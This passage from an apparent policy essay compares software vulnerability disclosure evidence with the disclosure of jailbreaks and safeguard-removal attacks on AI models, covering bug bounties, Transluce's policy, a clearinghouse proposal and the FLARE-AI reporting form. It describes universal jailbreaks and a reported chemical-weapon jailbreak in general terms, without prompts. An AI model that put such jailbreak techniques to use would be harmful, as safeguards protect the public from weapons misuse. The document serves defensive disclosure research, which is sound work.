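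This takes time and money, and outsiders have to trust people whose evidence they can't see. It helps if the reviewers are independent of the companies whose models are being tested. Hong and colleagues had a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publishing their trial and authorise its release. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models.

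## What did computer security learn from publishing exploits?

We have hardly any data on how many attackers use a jailbreak after a researcher publishes it, but we have more than twenty years of such data for ordinary software. Security researchers have counted attacks on software flaws before and after disclosure, and have compared flaws that have a public exploit (code, or sometimes instructions, for using the flaw to attack a system) with flaws that don't.

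### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early 1980s, people who found a security flaw usually told only the software's maker or a few administrators they trusted. In November 1988, a program called the Morris worm copied itself onto thousands of computers, a sizeable share of those on the internet, and administrators had no central place to get help. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports of flaws, passed them to the makers, and published advisories that told users how to protect themselves.

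Many researchers objected that this let makers leave a flaw unrepaired for as long as the public didn't know about it. From 1993, researchers could publish flaws in detail on a mailing list called Bugtraq. According to Arora, Nandkumar and Telang's *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), people published flaws on such lists even when there was no patch (an update that repairs the flaw), and sometimes included the exploit code. This practice is called full disclosure.

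Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and then usually publishes by a fixed date, whether or not a patch is ready. CERT/CC set its limit at 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days since 2014. Since 2021 it has usually held back the technical details for 30 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to install it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes 90 days as a common allowance.

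The deadline is a threat to publish, and it works only if the finder can do so. A finder whom the maker ignores can often get the flaw listed in CVE, the international catalogue of known software flaws, through an independent organisation, and publish anyway. But since 2021, Chinese regulations have forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. The threat also works only if the maker can repair the flaw, which isn't always possible with AI models.

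### The case for and against full disclosure

People who favour full disclosure argue that publicity embarrasses makers into fixing flaws, and that users can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. An administrator who knows about the flaw can switch off the affected feature while waiting for a patch, and can run a working exploit against their own systems to see which are vulnerable. Companies that sell detection software can use the exploit to write a signature, which is a rule for detecting the attack.

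Opponents of publishing exploits reply that attackers also read the mailing lists where exploits appear. The software's maker may need weeks to write a patch, and many users then take weeks more to install it, so the exploit works on them in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds up repair. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found software makers released patches earlier when flaws were disclosed early, and another that found makers lost stock-market value after a disclosure. They also cite an economic model in which a well-chosen deadline is better for society than either secrecy or instant disclosure, because it can push the maker to fix the flaw without leaving users exposed from the first day. Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, doubted that disclosure did more good than harm. He argued in 2004 that finding flaws had not made software much better,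 so there was little benefit to weigh against the attacks.

### What attackers do after a disclosure

Arora and colleagues measured the attacks with 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet with no real users, so traffic reaching them is almost certainly hostile. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and some had a patch.

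In one study, flaws that became public drew about 0.74 more attacks per computer per day than flaws that stayed secret. The increase was only about 0.11 in a regression that controlled for fixed differences between the flaws. Patches also seem to have helped attackers, presumably because attackers could study what the patch changed. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time.

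These estimates are shaky. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks during the study, and patching a known flaw appeared to raise or lower attacks depending on how the researchers accounted for the passage of time. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, had far more data and asked a question closer to the one a researcher faces. They compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had first told the makers or security companies. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, dating from 2006 and 2007 according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was larger when many other flaws came out at the same time,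 perhaps because defenders were busy. But the total number of attacks was about the same either way, because attacks on the fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra interpret the attacks' earlier end as a sign that full disclosure also made defenders act faster, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they infer the defenders' behaviour from the attackers'. An equal number of attacks also doesn't mean equal harm. An attack in the first week, before anyone has a patch, is more likely to succeed than one six months later, and an alert records an attempt whether or not it succeeded.

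*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts how Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before the flaws were public. They found 18 in 2012. Attackers had been using them for 312 days on average before disclosure, and afterwards the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That is the largest rise, not a typical one, and it starts from a very low level. Someone with an exploit that nobody else knows about has good reason to use it sparingly, so a flaw might go from one attack to 100,000 once others learn of it. Still, the figure shows that "attackers already have this" can be true when most attackers don't have it. Some attackers had each of these 18 exploits for weeks or years, but most did not. In the formula for added uplift, a0 was close to 1 for a tiny group and close to 0 for everyone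 else.

This is consistent with Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that full disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged. They compared two ways of making a flaw public, while Bilge and Dumitraş compared attacks before and after a flaw became public.

### Most public exploits are not used in attacks

All these figures concern the disclosure of flaws, but researchers release working code for far fewer of them. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, or about 4%. The median time from a flaw's publication to the release of exploit code was two days, but some exploits came out much later, which raised the mean to 91 days.

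*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a proof of concept for 21.1% of the flaws in CVE. They searched 13 sites, including public bug trackers, and counted written instructions as well as code.

Attackers ignore most public exploits. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) compared several lists of software flaws with the flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. Among flaws with a proof of concept in a public database, 4.08% were on Symantec's list, compared with 2.10% of flaws without one. Among flaws included in exploit kits, the packaged attack tools that criminals buy on the black market, 75.73% were on the list. Kit sellers choose flaws that are worth attacking, so the packaging can't account for the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that a proof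 of concept in a database is far from being a tool that criminals use.

Later data show a stronger link between public exploit code and attacks. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Of these, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. So about one in five flaws with public code had a recorded attack, compared with about one in forty of the rest. Even so, about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, using different records, found a dated public exploit for 36.4% of 3,758 exploited flaws.

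The connection between published exploits and attacks is loose for several reasons. An exploit is useful only if enough worthwhile targets run the software. Skilled attackers write their own exploits and keep them private. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best expected return, so an additional exploit may go unused.

The records of attacks are also poor. Catalogues usually give the date when somebody reported an attack, which may be months or years after it began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced their own data to its sources and found that one collection program had been recording the publication of an exploit as an attack. This error accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. In uncorrected data of this kind, attacks would seem to follow published code immediately, because the two dates would often come from the same event.

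### Does a published proof of concept work?

Many published exploits also fail when somebody tries them. Dang and colleagues took 150 flaws with at least one public proof of concept and asked security researchers, all with more than three years' experience, to reproduce the attacks. The researchers succeeded with 42 (28.0%) using only the published reports. The reports often left out which version of the software was vulnerable, what system to run it on, or one of the steps.

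After the participants filled in the gaps and corrected errors, the total rose to 118 (78.7%). For 27 of the 76 additional flaws, they combined details from several reports about the same flaw. For the other 49, they used a language model to guess the missing details, diagnose error messages or rewrite outdated code.

The form of the report made a large difference. When the proof of concept was code, participants eventually got 79 of 83 to work, spending about three hours on each. When it was a list of steps or text to enter by hand, they got 39 of 67 to work, spending about five and a half hours on each. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much more readers get from code than from a description, although the two sets of reports may have covered different kinds of flaw.

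The 28% could be too low as a measure of what attackers get. Most of the final failures happened because the researchers could not set up the vulnerable software, for example because the old version was no longer distributed. An attacker can skip that step by finding someone who still runs the software. But reproducing a flaw in a laboratory may only mean making a program crash, and an attacker who wants to steal files has more work to do.

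### How much does the code add?

To separate the effect of exploit code from the effect of disclosure, somebody would have to disclose many flaws in the same way and release code for a random half of them. Nobody is likely to do this on purpose. Existing studies rely on the code that finders chose to release, and finders write exploits for serious flaws and widely used software, which attackers also prefer.

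Arora and colleagues included a separate term for whether an exploit was available and found no significant effect. This is very weak evidence that code makes no difference, because they counted written explanations without code as exploits, and their data included so few attacked flaws that the effect seems to have been hard to estimate.

The study closest to this question compared flaws whose exploit code was released before the patch with flaws whose code was released after it, using data from nearly 500 organisations. Attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the code was released first. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the study for Kenna Security, which sells software for managing flaws. Cyentia's earlier volume, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, examined 473 exploited flaws from 2019. Attackers were ahead of defenders for about 9 of the 15 months it covered, but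 for 12 months when the code was released before the patch.

The analysts also tested whether releasing exploit code early helped defenders, and found no sign that it did. Organisations took an average of 63 days to repair flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days to repair the others. Detection signatures for the first group also came out later. These results contradict a standard argument for releasing code early, at least for flaws that have no patch yet.

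Kenna Security overstates the finding when it says that the study ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks. The analysts counted time from the day of the patch, so if a software maker is slow to produce one, attacks will seem to come earlier even if the attackers did nothing sooner. People may also release exploit code before a patch because attacks have already started, or because the maker has ignored their reports. Publishing the code before the patch usually means publishing the flaw before the patch too, so the 98 days include the effect of both.

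The study provides less evidence about exploit code published after the patch, as is normal under coordinated disclosure. Flaws with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. The code probably accounts for some of that difference, but the popularity of the affected software could explain much of it.

Mosk's study is a different kind of test because disclosures and exploit code both rose suddenly for a reason other than attackers' interest. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of these companies with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and with 26 other large firms. Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with access more than doubled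 the number of flaws they disclosed.

Outside researchers kept pace, publishing exploits for the new flaws at about the same rate as before. In the comparison with the 26 large firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. But there was no detectable increase in the number that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure, which stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group.

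The numbers are small, and Mosk says a moderate change in either direction could have gone undetected, though not a doubling. Exploit code and disclosures also increased together, so this study, like the others, can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of disclosure. It is still evidence against the assumption that attacks increase in proportion to the number of public exploits. But the comparison includes only flaws published up to May 2026, when attackers had no open-weight model nearly as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview.

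### When AI can write the exploit

Researchers have long defended publishing exploits by arguing that attackers could work them out from the patch. This is the software version of the "already public" argument, and its strength used to depend on how many attackers had the skill to do so. In 2008, researchers showed that a program could generate some exploits from patches automatically. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) examined Firefox, whose developers made security fixes public before users received the update. An attacker who could pick these fixes out from the other changes would have had about ten times as long to attack users as one who waited for the announcement, but would still have needed the expertise to write the exploit.

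Lee's tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed that a model can now write the exploit, and anyone can download that model. But in a test that Mosk cites, on 898 real flaws, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for only 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for only 120. An exploit written by a human expert could still help an attacker with the flaws that neither model exploited in the test.

This changes the value of a published proof of concept. If attackers can get an exploit from the patch, a published one adds less, because a0 is already higher. But models also make incomplete publications more useful. Leaving out a few steps used to stop most readers of middling skill, but participants in the study by Dang and colleagues filled such gaps with ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Publishing a description and withholding the code therefore protects less than it did. Defenders can use the same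 models to write their own tests, so they also need published exploits less.

Withholding a finished exploit still gives some protection, because a published one is free and works immediately, while getting one from a model takes money, a suitable setup and enough knowledge to tell whether the result works.

The case for a 90-day delay is harder to judge, because AI gives reasons both to shorten and to lengthen it. A delay protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves in the meantime. As more attackers get models that search code well, a flaw becomes less likely to stay secret for three months, which favours a shorter deadline.

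Makers, however, already often need more than 90 days to fix a flaw. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to makers. Before Project Glasswing, the companies that later got access had fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through the programme within 90 days, and other makers 35%. The extra discoveries did not noticeably slow fixes, but this result covers only flaws that makers fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, whereas Mosk measured roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, so there may be a long queue of unrepaired flaws. If finders shortened their deadlines and makers did not get faster, more flaws would become public without a patch, which is when full disclosure helps attackers most.

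The campaign website Zero Day Clock argues that the time defenders have to respond is approaching zero. It tracks the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, using only flaws with a known exploit. A flaw that attackers exploited before disclosure counts as zero hours, so the median can fall because more of these flaws turn up, even if attackers aren't reacting to disclosures any faster. This makes the median a poor guide to how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before publishing it.

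Withholding technical details for 30 days after a patch is released gives users time to install it, but protects them only from attackers who can't learn the flaw from the patch itself, and AI is making that group smaller. Installing the patch faster also protects users from attackers who can. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded attacks on 63 flaws using servers spread across Amazon's cloud, and found that attacks can begin very soon after a flaw is announced. They calculated that automatically installed detection rules would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic. They recommend that the people who find flaws and the companies that make the software involve the companies that write these rules early, so that the rules can go out with the announcement or before it.

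## Which disclosure rules carry over to AI models?

When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, "responsible disclosure" is another name for coordinated disclosure, and OpenAI's critics also drew on that field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who rebuilt GPT-2, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months. The team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a poor way to provide security.

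Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, used the comparison with security research most freely. He first criticised OpenAI's caution, arguing that these models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this was a reason to release them, as it is with security research tools.

Shevlane and Dafoe, who collected these examples, thought AI researchers were applying conclusions that depend on particular facts about software. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. When there is no such easy fix, knowing about a weakness helps defenders much less but still helps attackers just as much.

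### Fields without a cheap fix

In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in each affected building with ones that have no master key, which is expensive and inconvenient. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing a flaw like this was normal in computer security.

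Shevlane and Dafoe also compare software with viruses and nuclear weapons. Publishing research that helps people make a dangerous virus is easier to justify if the research also leads to a treatment, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Knowledge about nuclear weapons hardly helps defenders. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

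They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. But they were mostly thinking of AI as a weapon against people. In one of their cases, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model itself, which the company running the model can do something about. Their argument is therefore much stronger for some attacks on AI models than for others.

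### A software bug, a jailbreak and a set of downloaded weights

| | Software bug | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Safeguard removal on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on a private report? | The software's maker | The company running the model | The developer, but only for later models |
| Is there a fix? | Usually | Often for the particular attack, less often for the underlying weakness | None for weights already released |
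| Does the fix reach every copy? | Only where users install it | Yes, on the company's own servers | No |
| What does a delay buy? | Time to write and install a patch | Time to block the attack | Nothing for existing copies |

Someone who finds a software bug can set a deadline for disclosing it because both sides know roughly what has to be done by then. Anthropic aims to share details of the flaws it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they aren't, or once a patch is out.

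People disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually block a jailbreak once it knows about it. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave Google's view in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*: any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

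A company can train a filter to recognise one attack and still be open to the next. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple, public techniques. Blocking one of them removes only a small part of the problem unless the same filter also stops similar jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a filter can do this, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

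Delaying publication still helps a good deal here. In the earlier example of a thousand would-be attackers, publication gave 89 more people a usable jailbreak. If the company blocks the jailbreak first, those 89 learn a technique that no longer works. Some may be able to adapt it, which is a reason to withhold the exact prompts even after the fix.

No fix for safeguard removal reaches weights that people have already downloaded, and Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing those copies. Delaying publication of a new technique by 90 days does keep it from people who don't already know it during that time. But every copy is just as vulnerable afterwards, so the delay postpones the extra misuse without preventing any that follows publication. The researcher therefore has to choose between publishing the details and withholding them for good, or at least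 until they no longer matter.

### What notice can do for the next release

The developer of an open-weight model may still want to hear about an attack, because it will probably release another model. Casper and colleagues describe several changes it could make to the next one. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can give less dangerous help if someone removes its refusals. It could train the model in ways that make its safeguards harder to remove, and test attacks on it before release. It could also offer the model only as a hosted service at first, and watch how people use it before publishing the weights.

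How much a private report helps a developer depends on when it arrives. A model gets most of its knowledge from the first and longest stage of training, and that knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards. A developer that learns about a weakness after this stage might have to retrain the model from the beginning to address it by changing the training data. It would be easier to test the model against the new attack and decide whether to delay releasing the weights. A researcher who knows that a release is weeks away therefore has a much better reason to notify the developer privately than one studying a model released last year.

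Filtering training data doesn't always work either. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. One method described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. Filtering seems to give more lasting protection when it removes material on a whole field of science than when it targets a behaviour such as answering harmful requests. If a developer can't do anything useful with the information, telling it before publishing an attack is a courtesy.

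Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes advance notice to developers depend partly on whether a problem can be fixed. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted this version in August 2026. It generally gives developers advance notice of a "security vulnerability", which it defines partly as a problem with a specific, feasible technical fix. It will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort and both sides agree to wait longer. Universal jailbreaks count as security vulnerabilities if they meet the definition. For most other problems with a model's behaviour, Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice, based partly on whether the developer is likely to fix them in the time available.

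By this definition, removing safeguards from weights that are already public would not be a security vulnerability, because nobody can fix it. Transluce covers this case with an exception for hazardous information. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, and it says this is especially likely for open-weight models that nobody can feasibly patch. This seems right for details that would add to what attackers can do. Transluce doesn't treat the lack of a patch as a reason to publish immediately, although it could be one if the technique were already common knowledge.

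### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks?

A researcher who wants a company to fix a jailbreak of its hosted model before publication needs a way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for doing so. Both pay researchers for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information from their models, but only researchers they have accepted and who have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

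The companies' own terms largely confirm this. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants get a set of harmful biology questions and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer them in detail. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and has sole discretion over payment. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside it, "even resolved ones".

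In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants still have to sign an NDA, which under the April terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications. For conventional security flaws, OpenAI pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, a sum it reserves for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

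OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but jailbreaks are outside its scope. When it launched the programme in March, OpenAI (2026) said it would consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This resembles Transluce's condition that a fix must exist. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only produce information people can easily find with a search engine.

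Google (2023) had a similar rule when it first set out which problems in its AI products could earn a reward. It excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was already online. Companies therefore use a version of the "already public" argument to decide which reports they want, which saves them from paying for trivial findings. But a jailbreak that gets only public information from today's model might get something new from the next one, in which case the company would have benefited from hearing about it early.

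By January 2026, anyone could submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. In the May 2026 rules of its bounty for software flaws, Anthropic put jailbreaks out of scope but gave an email address for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons safely and directly to a developer. Their complaint is still partly justified, because Anthropic promises no reply time for jailbreaks sent by either route and gives no clear terms for publishing them.

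According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

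Anthropic treats jailbreaks for hacking differently. In July 2026 it invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, though Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Researchers may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and they may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

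Except in the biology programme, these terms resemble the ones Anthropic already offered for flaws in its software. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had Fable 5 shut down days after its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, although Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws. The company then had good reason to show that it handled such reports well. That is plausible, but a company might reasonably be more secretive about biology even without any pressure, because defenders use knowledge of software flaws every day, whereas few people outside a small group of specialists can use a method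 for getting weapons information for protection.

This would justify keeping the questions, the answers and perhaps the exact prompts secret. It seems a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took two months to fix it.

### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Google has explained its position more fully than the others. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its reward programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other users is hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite.

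Google's staff also struggled to reproduce reports. The same model can reply differently to the same prompt, so when a reported attack fails, they can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a change. That rate was similar to the rate for its other products, so the in-scope reports don't seem to have been unusually poor.

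By October 2025 Google had a further reason for keeping content issues out of its reward programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, directed people with concerns about content to the feedback buttons inside Google's products, which record the model version and context that its safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for such issues.

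Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons. They could mark a reply as unsafe, but they couldn't describe the method behind it, got no acknowledgement, and couldn't find out whether anyone had acted. They also dispute that fixes must be slow. Google's record gives them some support, since SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse many more dangerous biology prompts in 2026 after Google added a check around the model. Training a model to resist jailbreaks in general may well take years, but a company can add or adjust a filter in the meantime.

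Most of Google's reasons are good objections to paying for each jailbreak, but much weaker objections to accepting and reading reports of them. A company that receives fifty versions of the same attack only needs to decide who was first if it has promised to pay that person. If repairs take a long time, the company needs to hear about serious jailbreaks earlier, and researchers need to know how long to wait before publishing.

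Google doesn't accept jailbreaks, but its terms for the flaws it does accept are less restrictive than those of its rivals' biology bounties. It asks researchers for reasonable notice and doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. Brown and Jaycox describe the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". The two rivals that pay for jailbreaks require researchers to keep them confidential.

### What an open-ended agreement changes

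A disclosure deadline works because the researcher can threaten to publish, and a researcher who signs an agreement with no end date gives up that threat. The company has its own reasons to fix the jailbreak and may still do so promptly, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

The agreements may also stop warnings from reaching other companies. Many jailbreaks work on several developers' models, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether participants may tell a second developer. Anthropic's biology terms, read literally, forbid this without consent. A researcher could then be barred from warning a competitor whose model is still vulnerable to an attack that Anthropic has already blocked.

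Companies also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is. One developer may rate a jailbreak as very serious while another considers it minor, and outsiders usually can't see the criteria. Gleave's organisation has better access than most, yet he and Barton-Cooper describe developers disputing the severity of its findings and setting the timetable for fixes alone. They suspect that companies play down jailbreaks to protect their reputations, and that some may prefer not to acknowledge a report in case a court later treats the acknowledgement as proof that they knew about the danger. These suspicions are reasonable, but the evidence is mostly their own experience, and people whose job is finding jailbreaks may also be inclined to rate them as serious. An independent grader would be useful whichever side is right. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks,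 developed with other companies, which at least lets outsiders see how it would score one.

### A clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers should be able to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers should also be able to inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers should publish their grading criteria, have an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year and on more subjects.

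In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to respond, after which the researcher could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

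A clearinghouse would solve the problem of the second developer and restore a deadline. It would also create a collection of working jailbreaks, some of them unrepaired, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. And it works only if someone can respond before the deadline. If an attack removes safeguards from public weights, the clearinghouse could only warn developers about to release similar models.

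### How FLARE-AI sends a report

Part of this system already exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an open-source form that can send one report to many organisations. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, security agencies and AI incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Reporters were asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, depending on the system, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the companies' forms existed. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

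Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT. The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

In this case, the answers might be no, yes and no. The form then shows only the relevant questions, including some about how an attacker might use the flaw. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. Because the reporter has named Claude and ChatGPT as the affected systems, the suggested recipients include Anthropic and OpenAI, along with coordinators such as CERT/CC and incident databases. The reporter selects from these, and FLARE-AI sends each one selected a copy in a standard format that the recipient's software can read.

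The reporter can also download the report and send it privately, or not send it at all. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which avoids the main danger of a clearinghouse. It also means FLARE-AI can't grade a jailbreak, set a deadline or check whether anybody fixed it, so those tasks remain with the recipients.

Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to report real flaws using early versions of FLARE-AI, and changed the form where people got stuck. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the project but note that it depends on companies choosing to engage. FLARE-AI can deliver a report to a company that doesn't accept jailbreaks, but the company can ignore it as easily as an email. At least some interest exists inside Google, since Mark Jaycox, who helped explain why Google's bounty excludes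 jailbreaks, co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper.

### What legal protection do researchers have?

Testing whether a hosted model will give dangerous help usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In computer security, many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and report them properly.

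In its bounty rules for software flaws, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers it judges to have acted in good faith. The rules exclude jailbreaks, so it isn't clear that someone who emails one to the company is protected. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox say this allows academics, journalists and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. The exception is helpful but narrower than a promise not to sue.

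A company also can't promise that a prosecutor won't act, or that another company whose model has the same weakness will be as tolerant. The law is strictest about sexual images of children, where merely possessing the evidence can be a crime, even if an AI generated it. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't accept a report from anyone who answers yes to its third question, and directs them to the appropriate authorities instead. Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbours essential and acknowledge that a better form doesn't settle who is liable.

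Transluce uses advance notice as a bargaining tool. It may publish without first warning a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect the people who test their models, but if the company could have fixed the flaw, some of the harm from not warning it falls on its users.

Researchers who work on downloaded weights have less to fear from the developer, because they run the model on their own machines and have no account to lose. Legal risk is therefore greatest for jailbreaks of hosted models, where a private report can be most useful. A researcher who is afraid to report a jailbreak privately may stay silent or post it anonymously on social media, where attackers can use it before the company can respond.

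## What do AI security researchers release, and what reasons do they give?

Few AI developers have a proper route for reporting a jailbreak, and reporting one can't fix weights that people have already downloaded. Researchers therefore largely decide for themselves what to release. Many explain the decision in an ethics or disclosure statement, often in a few sentences. Many of these statements include some version of the "already public" argument, but the reasons researchers give don't always match what they did.

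### A survey of 80 papers

Heather Lent and colleagues looked for such explanations in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, and based the advice in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* on what they found. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of research papers, for "security" together with terms for kinds of attack, such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid skewing the results. Sixty of the papers are from 2019 to 2023 and twenty are from 2024.

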